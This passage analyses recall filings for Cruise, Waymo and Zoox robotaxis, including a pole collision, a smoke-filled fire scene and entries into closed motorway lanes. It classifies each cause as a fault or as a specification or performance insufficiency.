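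Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles. According to the Quinn Emanuel report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, the crash caused its first pedestrian injury in over five million miles. At the estimated rates, the chance of at least one such collision in five million miles is between 5 and 39 percent, so Cruise could easily have driven that far without discovering the problem. But the general condition, a person on the ground near the car after a collision, also appears in Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037*, which describes a robotaxi that started to move in May 2025 after an e-scooter rider had hit it and fallen beside it.

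Parts of the public version of Exponent's analysis are heavily redacted, and Koopman recommends assuming that both investigation reports present the most favourable picture for Cruise. It is therefore unclear whether the wrong classification came from training data, a hand-written rule or the sensors' limited view.

### Waymo and the utility pole

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix. It was travelling at 13 km/h, according to The Robot Report, and nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covers 672 vehicles, lists four conditions that all had to be true for such a collision:

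1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
2. The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
3. The pole was in the car's intended path.
4. There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

This list mixes scenario conditions with weaknesses of the car. The triggering condition is a pole in the road and in the car's path, with no other obstacle nearby. The low score is an output insufficiency, and the missing edge is a shortcoming of the map. Waymo doesn't define the damage score, but it is presumably an estimate of how much harm a collision with an object would do. The perception system must have detected the pole, since it gave the pole a score.

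The pole's low score could have come from a performance insufficiency, if a learned component misjudged the pole, or from an insufficiency of specification, if engineers had written a rule that gave poles a low score. The Robot Report describes the update as correcting an "error in the software", which could also mean a programming bug, a systematic fault under ISO 26262. *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024) notes no indication of an equipment malfunction, but this doesn't rule out a bug.

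The map defect could also be either a fault or an insufficiency. Waymo wrote that it updated the map so that it "meets Waymo specifications" near poles. If the specifications already required a hard edge there, the person or tool that made the map didn't follow them, which suggests a fault. If Waymo added the requirement after the crash, the specification was insufficient. The filing doesn't include the cause of the defect, so the crash may have involved both a fault and an insufficiency.

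Waymo changed both the software and the map, and all affected cars had both updates by 6 June. Either correction should have been enough to prevent this collision, because all four conditions had to be true for it to happen. The low score and the missing map edge were therefore each only one part of a multiple-point failure. In future cases, the new map edge helps only with poles that Waymo has mapped, while a better score can also help with newly installed posts.

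### Smoke and closed lanes in 2026

Two recalls from July 2026 concern perception more directly. On 20 June, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into an active fire scene. Heavy smoke obscured the scene, and no cones marked it. Quartz (2026) places the event in Las Vegas. The car braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, and a remote employee then guided it out. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the software may not detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at emergency scenes. The smoke was the triggering condition, and the missing or late detection was the output insufficiency.

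The kind of insufficiency depends on what the software was already supposed to do. Zoox writes that its update "enhances existing capability" to detect smoke, which suggests a performance insufficiency. TTNews' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke* describes the same update as adding smoke detection, which would suggest that the specification had left it out. Zoox's wording is the better evidence, but Zoox left the cause field blank in its filing and didn't explain whether the existing capability covered smoke this dense.

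Waymo's recall involved more cars and more events. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars drove past ramp closure signs into motorway construction zones in Phoenix in April. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

The triggering conditions were closed ramps in Phoenix and lines of cones in the Bay Area, possibly together with another hazard that the cars were avoiding. Waymo attributes the Bay Area events to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the motorway "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. This leaves open whether the perception system didn't report the construction zone, so the planner couldn't take it into account, or did report it and the planner still chose the closed lane.

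Failing to recognise a closure is a performance insufficiency if the specification required the car to recognise it. Wrong priorities are a specification insufficiency if engineers set them, but the label is less clear if the planner learned them from data. Waymo's engineers could partly settle this by checking the perception system's recorded output for each event. They could also add the missing construction zone to the recordings and rerun the planner. If the simulated car then stayed out of the closed lane, the failure to recognise the closure was the problem.

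Waymo suspended or restricted motorway driving, then updated the software between 16 and 29 June. The update improved recognition, gave construction zones a higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also improved how it identifies planned closures in advance, which helps even when a car's cameras fail to recognise a sign. The repair fits both labels because it changed recognition and priorities.

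It doesn't seem to have solved the problem. In November, Waymo announced another recall because its cars might enter closed motorway lanes and continue driving in them. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, reports that the recall came days after California barred the cars from its motorways. It affected all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the remedy was still in development and no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem had been reported.

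The second recall doesn't prove that Waymo misdiagnosed the problem behind the first. The June update may have fixed the known situations while other closures exposed the same weakness, or it may have improved recognition too little. The published accounts don't establish which happened. Waymo has had similar difficulty with stopped school buses. Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, reports that its cars kept passing them illegally after a software update and a recall of 3,067 vehicles, and that NHTSA is investigating.
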